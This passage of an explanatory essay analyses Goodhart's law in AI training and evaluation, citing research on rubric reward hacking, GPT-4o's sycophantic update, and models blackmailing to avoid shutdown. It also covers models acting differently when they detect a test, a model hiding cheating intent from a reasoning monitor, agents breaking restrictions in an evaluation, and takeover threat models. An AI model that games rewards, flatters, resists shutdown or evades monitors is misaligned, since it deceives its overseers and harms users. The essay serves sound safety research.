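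Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown this imbalance caused the decline, and that their reference judges are also AI models. They also trained each configuration only once. Still, the same judges gave different judgments with and without a rubric, which is strong evidence that the rubric left out things that influenced their judgments when they didn't use it.

They also tested a warning sign that required fewer resources. They gave the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the time the reference models' scores did, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. But it can't reveal a gap in the rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned that rubric.

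Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each training step on a random selection of criteria, so a fixed template is less likely to score well. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritises criteria that software can check and shows the AI grader only the evidence it needs. Policies can also exploit graders through flattery, self-praise and length. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives graders known biases to study how such behaviour develops and whether an automated detector catches it. These methods may reduce exploitation, but dropping or rearranging criteria can't add one the rubric's author forgot.

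### The thumbs-up button

Companies often combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was markedly *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

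OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in weights can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main signal but 3 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points lower overall. If the main signal's share drops to 70%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, even though its score on each signal is the same.

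The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward.

OpenAI began the release on a Thursday. By Sunday, staff had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. People at the top of the chain corrected the failure within days, though only after the public had used the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI later called its explanation an early assessment, and it reported no experiment isolating the effect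 of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

### Training for the test

Developers can also optimise the last proxy in the chain, the test score. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct this in Claude.

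Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases similar to the test, in which the AI always behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. The training had made the test less useful as a warning without making the model much safer in other situations.

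Next, the researchers tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on these worked just as well on the test, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

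Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem mainly to a gap in earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the test gave the model control of tools such as email. Selecting training examples with the reward model worked even worse than simply keeping those where the AI behaved well, probably because the reward model's scores, too, were unreliable in such situations.

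Anthropic now trains Claude on documents about the constitution, then on examples of good responses to difficult questions, and then by reinforcement learning in varied settings. In one experiment, training on constitutional documents and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

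Other results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared training on documents about aligned AI with training on documents about misaligned AI. Both produced similar scores on realistic tests. The documents about misaligned AI made behaviour worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. Because the model and documents differed from Anthropic's, the study doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it suggests that the benefit depends on details that nobody yet understands well.

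Optimising for tests can also produce improvements that extend beyond those tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would improve several safety benchmarks at once. The study covered ten types of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer audits and on larger models. A policy probably has fewer ways to do well on several benchmarks than on one without improving more generally. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the training cases all resembled one kind of test.

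These successes are not yet typical. Lindsey (2026), who studies what happens inside models (interpretability), writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Does the error grow along the chain?

Graders' random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but mistakes they share, such as the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers, pass into the reward model and then into the policy. Some steps can also remove errors. Bai and colleagues found that using all 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using the same one every time.

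Researchers can find out where quality is lost by changing one link in the chain and keeping the rest the same. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment comes close to this by comparing a weak grader with a strong one. In the medical runs, overall quality as judged without a rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The weak grader's extra mistakes seem to account for more than half of the loss in its runs. The rubric probably explains much of the rest, although the strong grader made mistakes too.

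Even this experiment uses the opinions of AI judges as its final measure. Gao and colleagues measured the step from reward model to policy, but the gold model they treated as the truth was itself a proxy for human preferences. Anthropic calls its automated audits "only proxies for real-world misalignment". None of these measures covers the whole chain, from what the developers wanted to what the model does in use.

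The last link has a further problem if models behave differently when they detect a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. When researchers suppressed signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised a test, the rate rose to 8%. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on cases resembling its blackmail test. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative, since Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without it.

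To measure the whole chain, people who understand the developers' intentions would have to judge a sample of real conversations without a rubric or the ratings used as a reward. OpenAI's expert testers did something like this before the GPT-4o release and noticed a problem that did not show up in the numbers. But their impression was vague, and the company gave more weight to the positive results from users.

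### How a training run differs from a firm

As in a firm, a good result at one level can hide a failure at another. But a salesperson can tell the head of sales that counting calls is a bad idea, bargain for another target or resign, and each of these gives the company some information about the problem. A policy in training does not bargain or resign, and the algorithm just makes high-scoring responses more likely, so developers have to look for the failure themselves.

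A firm's levels also operate at the same time. If revenue drops because calls are too short, the head of sales can change the target next week. AI developers usually collect judgments, train a reward model on them and then keep that model fixed while they train the policy. By the end, the policy may produce responses unlike any that the graders saw. Some researchers now revise rubrics during training, which makes the process more like a firm's and may let the regulator respond sooner.

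One large advantage of training in sequence is that developers can save every version. They can then repeat a run with a different grader and compare the results, or return an old version to service, as OpenAI did in about a day. Wells Fargo couldn't test different sales goals by repeating the same year with the same employees.

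## What the dynamic patterns add to the four-way Goodhart classification

When a reward model or a test score misleads AI developers, they can ask which of the four forms of Goodhart's law is the cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines these forms by how a single proxy stops tracking a single goal under optimization pressure. In its model, a regulator wants a high value of a goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, so it sets a threshold and accepts every state of the system in which *M* is high enough. The regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms are different reasons why *G* can be lower than expected in the accepted states.

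The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. In the regressional form, *M* is *G* plus random noise, and the regulator can discount high scores. If the goal and the noise both follow bell curves centered on zero with equal spread, the best guess of *G* is half of *M*. Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest form to beat. In the extremal form, a discount based on ordinary cases doesn't help. For example, an instrument may under-read any wind above the speed it was built for. In the causal form, the regulator's action breaks the link between *M* and *G*. For example, a company that builds many windmills where the wind is strongest may slow the wind there.

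Gao and colleagues used the classification to interpret overoptimisation. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting longer answers then doesn't improve quality. They didn't expect the adversarial form in 2022, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model. They warned that their formulas might break down once models could do so.

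### Agents in the adversarial form

The classification accounts for agents. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form has a regulator and agents with their own goals, and it comes in two main versions.

In one form of Goodhart failure, the agent acts first because it knows how the regulator will choose. Suppose an employer hires on a test score that reflects both ability and exam technique. A recruitment agency that earns a commission can put forward only clients with good exam technique. The employer then hires many of them, although they are no more able than other applicants.

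In the other version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a "cobra effect", the regulator pays agents for the metric. Each agent's goal becomes its old goal plus *M*, and the agent raises *M* through a cause the regulator overlooked, as Hanoi's rat farmers did.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that there are "clearly further dynamics worth exploring". Their models include how agents respond to the regulator, but not how the regulator then responds.

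### Inference and control

In an appendix, John and colleagues sort the four forms into two pairs. They treat the regressional and extremal forms as problems of inference, in which the world stays the same but the search for a high score moves into a region where the proxy is a poor guide. They treat the causal and adversarial forms as problems of control, in which someone's actions change how the proxy and the goal are related.

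John and colleagues then argue that all four types fit their own mechanism. Noise and bends in the relationship between proxy and goal also have causes, which affect the two unequally, as exam technique did in the teacher example. They add that a faulty inference becomes a causal matter once somebody acts on it. For example, they write that a robot makes the measure worse when it acts on a bad estimate.

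That last step goes too far. A basketball team that drafts the tallest recruits will be somewhat disappointed, but its choice doesn't make height a worse guide to the ability of next year's recruits. The distinction between open and closed failure fits this case better. The team's failure is open unless recruits start inflating their measured height, for example by wearing thick insoles.

John and colleagues also call the causal and adversarial forms functionally equivalent, because they differ only in how the proxy rises. But that difference matters to a regulator planning a correction, because people who cut off rats' tails for a bounty will look for a way around a better bounty, while wind doesn't change in response to a better wind model.

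### After the proxy has failed

The theory of treadmills and cascades adds five things the classification leaves out: the regulator's response, the speed of exploitation relative to correction, the survival of uninformative proxies, growing complexity, and the level at which a goal is set. To illustrate speed, suppose a policy in training takes four weeks on average to find an exploit, and developers take one week to notice and remove it. The exploit is then active for one week in five. If the developers need twelve weeks, it is active three-quarters of the time. Both cases are classified as adversarial, but the developers are much worse off in the second. They could improve their position by detecting exploits sooner or by making them harder for the policy to find. Keith Harris's comparison of rates in animal signalling rests on a similar idea.

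### Is a treadmill only repetition?

A defender of the classification could reply that every round of a treadmill fits one of the four forms, so even a long sequence of failures contains no fifth form. For example, a forged signal is adversarial, and a preference pushed beyond its usual range is extremal.

This reply is right about the mechanisms, and John and colleagues' own appendix supports it. But the reply shows only that the dynamic patterns add no new way for a proxy to fail. In some cases, the patterns still lead to different predictions or remedies.

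A treadmill can make the remedy for regressional failure out of date. The regulator had worked out that it should halve every score, because the goal and the noise had equal variance. Suppose agents then learn ways to raise their scores that have nothing to do with the goal, and the variance of the noise triples. The best guess of *G* is now a quarter of *M*, so for an agent with a score of 4 it is 1, not the 2 that the old discount implies. A regulator who expects a treadmill will therefore keep measuring the goal independently and revise the discount, rather than correct the formula once as for a single regressional failure.

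The dynamic patterns add little when agents can't respond, or when the regulator chooses only once. A charity that picks one contractor for one job needs to know how its measure might mislead it, but not how contractors would adapt to that measure over ten years.

Progress is also easy to mistake for a treadmill. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call cases "benign" when selecting on a proxy makes it less and less informative among the selected, while the goal keeps improving. This happens when goal and error both follow bell curves. In the earlier example of a company that promotes the top 1% on a proxy, the proxy's correlation with the goal falls from 0.8 to about 0.38 among those promoted, although they are still far above average on the goal.

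A score that no longer separates the best candidates is therefore weak evidence of gaming. A new exploit that follows a correction would be better evidence of a treadmill, and researchers can look for one in records of AI training and testing.

### Retraining the reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how a policy can overoptimise a fixed reward model. When this happens, developers can collect judgments on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this retraining ends overoptimisation or restarts it.

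Wolf and colleagues used a small policy with 410 million parameters and even smaller reward models. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaced human judges. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setup eight times.

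| Judgments used | Where the policy starts each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds so far | The original policy | Best true scores and least overoptimisation |
| Newest round only | The original policy | Much better than one round, but below the best |
| A fixed-size sample from all rounds | The original policy | Similar to using the newest round only |
| A fixed-size sample from all rounds | The previous round's policy | Average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four |

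In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at the same distance, provided each round began from the original policy. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setup.

Part of the improvement came from more data, which Gao and colleagues had already found to help. But reward models trained on a constant amount of data also improved a great deal, so judgments of the policy's new outputs must have helped too.

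Overoptimisation restarts each round but gets weaker, which looks more like a regulator learning than a treadmill. This is probably because, in the best setup, the reward model kept the lessons of every earlier round while the policy started afresh. Embryos and mothers, by contrast, both inherit the results of earlier rounds. When Wolf and colleagues let the policy keep what it had learned, the outcome was much worse, though they attribute this partly to a loss of variety in its responses rather than to better exploitation of the reward model.

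The experiment also gave the regulator an advantage that developers lack, because the gold model's judgments were right by definition. When human graders share a mistake, such as a preference for flattery, retraining only makes the reward model reproduce that mistake more accurately. Four rounds with small models also can't show how a more capable policy would respond.

### Patching one exploit at a time

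Developers who discover an exploit can try to remove it without retraining everything. Whether another exploit replaces it depends on how much reward honest work receives.

Suppose a policy gets a reward for code that passes a set of tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, editing the test file passes 90%, and a more obscure trick that ends the program before the tests run passes 70%. If the developers lock the test file, training will tend to favour the second trick once the policy happens to try it. If they then block that too, honest work earns the most reward. Even without the second fix, honest work would earn more than the second trick if its success rate rose to 80%. Greater capability can therefore weaken a treadmill by making exploits less rewarding, but it may also let the policy discover exploits that a weaker one would have missed.

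In this example, the developers repair the test. They can also penalise signs of cheating, but this is riskier. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read the written reasoning of another that was learning to solve coding tasks. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model in training eventually learned to hide it and still cheated at a significant rate. They advised developers not to train strongly against a model's written reasoning, so that it remains useful for monitoring.

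This is a real example of one round of a treadmill. The written reasoning was a good proxy for cheating as long as nobody rewarded or punished the reasoning itself. Once it became part of the reward, training satisfied this new target without solving the original problem. The four forms explain why the monitor failed. The treadmill adds a practical reason to keep some sources of evidence out of the reward, because a correction that makes the developers' best source of evidence unreliable also slows their next correction.

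Repairs can also last. If locking a file actually prevents edits, it permanently removes the exploit of editing that file. The treadmill continues only if other exploits remain and score higher than honest work, or if the repair creates new ones.

### Chatbot Arena and its voters

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Because users can ask anything, this score should be harder to game than one based on a fixed set of questions.

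Voters liked long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, began to adjust scores for answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists (LMSYS, 2024). Length had by far the largest effect, according to Arena, as the site is now called. This was elaboration, because LMSYS, the regulator, kept the votes but changed how it interpreted them.

In 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena's rankings, where it reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version gave longer, more engaging answers than the public release, in an expressive, emoji-filled style that the public release lacked. LMArena then tightened its rules. The order of events fits a treadmill, and emojis weren't among the features LMSYS had listed. But nothing shows that Meta chose this style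 in response to the earlier correction, and longer answers were already a way to win votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports another way to get a high score. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

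The gap between the identical copies was pure luck, and it was within the site's margin of error of about 21 points. If 27 equally good versions had similar margins, the best of them would score roughly 20 points too high on average. This is regressional failure, and votes cast after the release should correct it. Arena says in *Our response* that this selection bias disappears quickly. But new votes won't correct the score of a version that Meta chose because voters like its style, since new voters will probably like it too.

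The example also shows that the type of Goodhart problem depends on the level of analysis. Within Meta, picking the best of 27 noisy scores is a regressional problem, because Meta may misjudge which version is best. For the site, Meta is an agent with its own aims, so the same choice looks adversarial. A version that scored well only by luck serves neither of them, while one that pleases voters without being more useful may still serve Meta but not the site.

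Singh and colleagues also tested what companies could gain by training on prompts from the site. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result, but the experiments with identical copies and training data don't depend on their opinion of the site.

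The site's planned changes dealt with only part of this. It said it would disclose that every company could test several versions, and would mark its retired models. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and limit the number of versions. Giving all companies the same opportunity makes the ranking fairer, but it doesn't stop any of them from choosing a lucky score.

### Coding tests that wear out

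SWE-bench, published in 2023, gives a model a bug report from a real software project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. Some tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Eighteen months later the company gave up on the new version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, all of which one of OpenAI's models had not solved reliably. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Models had also seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their tests required details missing from the bug reports. Those 31 problems add 6.2 percentage points to a score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months,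 though that rise may have come from different problems.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety also switched to it on its public dashboard because models were approaching the limit of the older test, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Within months OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable.

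Much of the 57-point gain is real progress. OpenAI's human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, so even if models had gone from failing all of those to passing all of them, at least 23 points must have come from other tasks.

A flawed test also becomes less informative as models improve, even if nobody games it. Suppose 16 of every 100 problems reject all correct answers. When a model solves half of the other 84, flawed problems account for 28% of its failures. When it solves 95% of them, flawed problems account for 79%, so most of the remaining failures reflect flaws in the test rather than the model's limitations.

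The flawed tests were an open failure. Programmers had written them to check a particular change to their software, not to grade other people's solutions, and SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem because its makers collected tasks in much the same way. Exposure to solutions is closer to a closed failure, since it raises scores without improving general skill, and companies have reason to keep versions that score well. But public code gets into training data even when nobody is seeking a higher score. OpenAI also found much less of this exposure in SWE-Bench Pro, so a new round of exploitation wasn't the main reason for dropping it.

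The sequence is therefore mostly turnover. Each test replaced the last, so it doesn't show the growing complexity that John and colleagues expect. A poor proxy also didn't stay in use for long. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June. A company probably loses little by dropping a test on which its rivals score about as well, so its position is easier than Princeton's was with grades.

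OpenAI also learned from one of the failures. GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible problems made the score less reliable, but it helped the company discover that solutions had leaked. This is a modest case of proxy appropriation. Developers could do the same with exploits that appear in training by treating each one as evidence of a flaw in the reward.

### What changes for training

The table matches each pattern with the closest of the four forms. Two patterns have no close match because they concern the regulator or a whole chain of proxies.

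| Pattern | Nearest static category | What the pattern adds | Consequence for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treadmill with escalation | Extremal or adversarial | The regulator demands more of the same proxy, and agents supply it | Check true quality before demanding a higher score |
| Treadmill with elaboration | Adversarial | A correction can become the next target | Keep some checks out of the reward, and look for new exploits after every repair |
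| Lingering proxy | None | The regulator may lose by dropping a poor proxy alone | Agree with other developers in advance when to retire a test |
| Cascade | None, though each link can fail in any of the four ways | Selection at the top can limit failures lower down | Judge the finished model independently, and let that judgment overrule the reward |
| Appropriation | Any of the four | A failure at one level can serve a goal at another | Use exploits to find flaws in rewards and tests |

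## Whether proxy failure is inevitable, and what follows for AI risk

AI developers can repair a reward, retire a test or keep some evidence out of training, but whatever they turn to next will usually be another proxy. John and colleagues think the same holds for almost anything that pursues a goal. Their argument has three steps:

1. A system that pursues a goal will typically have to use a proxy for it.
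2. Feedback based on the proxy creates pressure for proxy and goal to diverge.
3. They diverge unless something limits or offsets that pressure.

The conclusion is that proxy failure is an inherent risk of pursuing goals, not that every proxy will fail. Some writers on AI go much further and expect optimising a powerful system for an imperfect objective to end in disaster. Their conclusion needs extra premises, which are more contentious than the original three.

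### Why a regulator needs a proxy

A regulator faces three limits. It can reward only what it can observe, which is the limit of legibility. It can't rule out unforeseen failures without a model that predicts every consequence of everything the agents might do. It also has to choose between options, and if it ranks them consistently, so that it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it behaves as if it were scoring them on a single scale.

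The need to choose seems to contribute less to proxy failure than the limits on what regulators can observe and foresee. It explains why a regulator ends up with a single score, but a regulator with perfect information would have one too, and its score would be right.

A few goals hardly need a proxy. A program that checks a mathematical proof line by line tests validity itself, so an AI system rewarded for valid proofs has nothing to exploit unless the program has a bug. But people usually also want interesting theorems and formal statements that match the question they had in mind, and the program tests for neither.

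### Does feedback always create pressure?

Bruce Burns sees a proxy as an attempt to bring agents' goals into line with the regulator's, and thinks it is likely to fail when agents want something else and have the means to resist. In his medical example, doctors can decide how to treat a heart attack patient by asking at most three yes-or-no questions, about age, blood pressure and a racing heartbeat. If a hospital makes its doctors follow this rule, the rule is the hospital's proxy for saving lives. The rule will sometimes be wrong, because high blood pressure has more than one cause, but it shouldn't get worse with use, since the doctors presumably want to save lives too.

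This is a good reason to doubt that feedback always creates much pressure, but it has limits. Burns notes that people would probably drop a shortcut that got worse with use, so the ones in common use are a favourable sample. Agreement about the goal also can't protect a proxy from agents that have no goals, such as embryos. Similarly, developers can't rely on an AI policy to share their goal at the start of training, because the training is meant to instil that goal.

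Testing the last step of the argument requires specifying the goal, the proxy and how hard the system optimises. Several mathematical papers specify all three.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another.

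Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The AI's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the AI raises revenue and engagement by equal amounts while lowering the other two by equal amounts.

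| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | AI's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, because revenue and engagement start low, but it ends below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. As long as any omitted attribute is above its minimum, the AI can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for something the objective rewards.

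They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for any utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any change that goes far enough must be either infeasible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the proofs but argues that this condition on utility doesn't capture proxy failure. It is too weak because it shows only what would happen if attributes could fall far enough. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a total value of 4. Maximising happiness alone drives beauty to 0 but raises happiness to about 4.25, so the world ends up slightly better. Had both started at 3, the total would have fallen from 6 to 4.25. The condition is also too strong because it excludes any utility function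 with a worst possible value, even though proxies can fail under those functions too.

Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, optimisation that drives the feature to its minimum must leave things worse than they were at the start. The platform meets the condition. With no diversity, it could achieve a utility of at most 17.3, just below the 17.6 it started with.

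This argument for eventual harm is more modest and more convincing. But it covers only the end state of optimisation, not how soon things get worse, so a process that stops halfway may do only good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. If the AI leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and its objective weighs the rest correctly, any gain on the objective is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep changing the objective so that it covers whatever matters most at the time, provided the AI doesn't waste resources and acts slowly enough for them to react. Neth objects that this requires people to measure the things they left out because they couldn't measure them. Stopping the AI whenever things get worse is less demanding, since people only need to know the direction of change. Even that can be hard if the harm appears late or might have another cause.

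### How large the errors can get

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the goal plus an error. They show that the outcome of selecting strongly on the measure depends on how common very large errors are.

Suppose half of a large pool of candidates are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. Each candidate's score is its value plus a random error, and a regulator accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold. In one version, the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the other, they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning huge errors are rare but not negligible. Every error in this version is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³.

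| Score required | Share of good candidates, bell-curve errors | Share of good candidates, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 58% |

To score 10, a good candidate needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 10. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of at least 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one of at least 10, so almost everyone who scores 10 is good. If errors have heavy tails, it is only 1.4 times as likely, and a very high score mostly reflects luck.

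El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With heavy-tailed errors, stricter selection first raises the average value of the goal and then lowers it towards what a random choice would give. This can happen even when the measure is highly correlated with the goal. By their rough rule, a regulator whose measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal shouldn't select fewer than about the top 14%. The correlation would have to be 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely.

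Selection that does no better than chance is wasteful but hardly catastrophic. If errors are independent of the goal, selection can't do worse than chance on average, because a good candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a bad one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get unlimited harm only by letting the errors depend on the goal, with the heaviest tails for the worst options. The highest scores then come mostly from terrible options. This can happen even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal.

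Majka and El-Mhamdi identified the benign case, in which a score becomes less informative while the goal keeps improving. They also dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If the two follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error, the case stays benign whatever their correlation. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and selection pushes the goal towards its minimum. Unexpectedly, this happens faster when the tail is lighter.

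Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which options have the large errors, as well as how thick the tail is. For AI, the worrying possibility is a model that is both harmful and good at deceiving its graders, since its score would be furthest from its true value.

### Stopping before the decline

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of optimising a proxy reward in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. This decline was common but far from universal, though its frequency depends on the environments and rewards they chose.

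They also derived a rule for stopping training in time. The rule treats the proxy and the true reward as directions, and requires an upper limit θ on the angle between them. Optimisation tends to follow the proxy's direction until it reaches a limit on what any policy can achieve, then turns and moves along that limit. Each turn may lead away from the true reward. Training is safe as long as the proxy rises at more than sin θ times the fastest possible rate per unit of change in behaviour. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy's rate of increase falls below half the maximum.

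The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Its guarantee also fails if developers underestimate θ. To estimate θ directly, they need independent evidence of the true reward, such as expert judgement, which is hard to get for everything a chatbot might do.

### What a catastrophe would require

A flattering chatbot and a wasteful ornament can both be proxy failures, but neither threatens civilisation, so an argument from proxy failure to catastrophe needs at least three further premises.

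The agent has to be more capable than its regulator. Mihnea Moldoveanu points to this mismatch in sophistication. In his example, a salesperson earns extra commission by closing a year's sales in one quarter. The company can still add up its sales at the end of the year and change the scheme, but it wouldn't have that chance if it couldn't understand what the salesperson was doing.

AI shows early signs of this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The agents got past their restrictions, but people could still investigate what they had done.

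The harm also has to be extreme. Mathematical results about unlimited loss are a poor guide here because real losses are limited, but a limited loss can still be catastrophic. Human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI would both be finite losses, and nobody could reverse either.

Lastly, there may be nothing at a higher level to correct the failure. Bankruptcy and extinction correct firms and species partly by removing the failures, which helps only if others survive. Suppose each of 100 competing firms has a 5% chance per year of ruining itself through a bad proxy. About five would fail in the first year, and their customers would move to the remaining firms. If everyone depended on a single system with the same yearly risk, it would have a 64% chance of failing within 20 years, with no competitor to take over.

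### How strong is the case for alarm?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI is likely to meet these conditions if developers keep optimising it. Developers can't write down everything they want, and training with finite data and computing power doesn't fully instil even what they do write down. Because people's preferences are so complex, the gap between what they want and what the AI is trained to pursue can grow in many ways. Maier and colleagues therefore consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default.

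They then add *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. A capable AI with the wrong goal would therefore resist correction. Since nobody can predict the breaking point, Maier and colleagues want to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent.

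*'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quotes a more urgent warning from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

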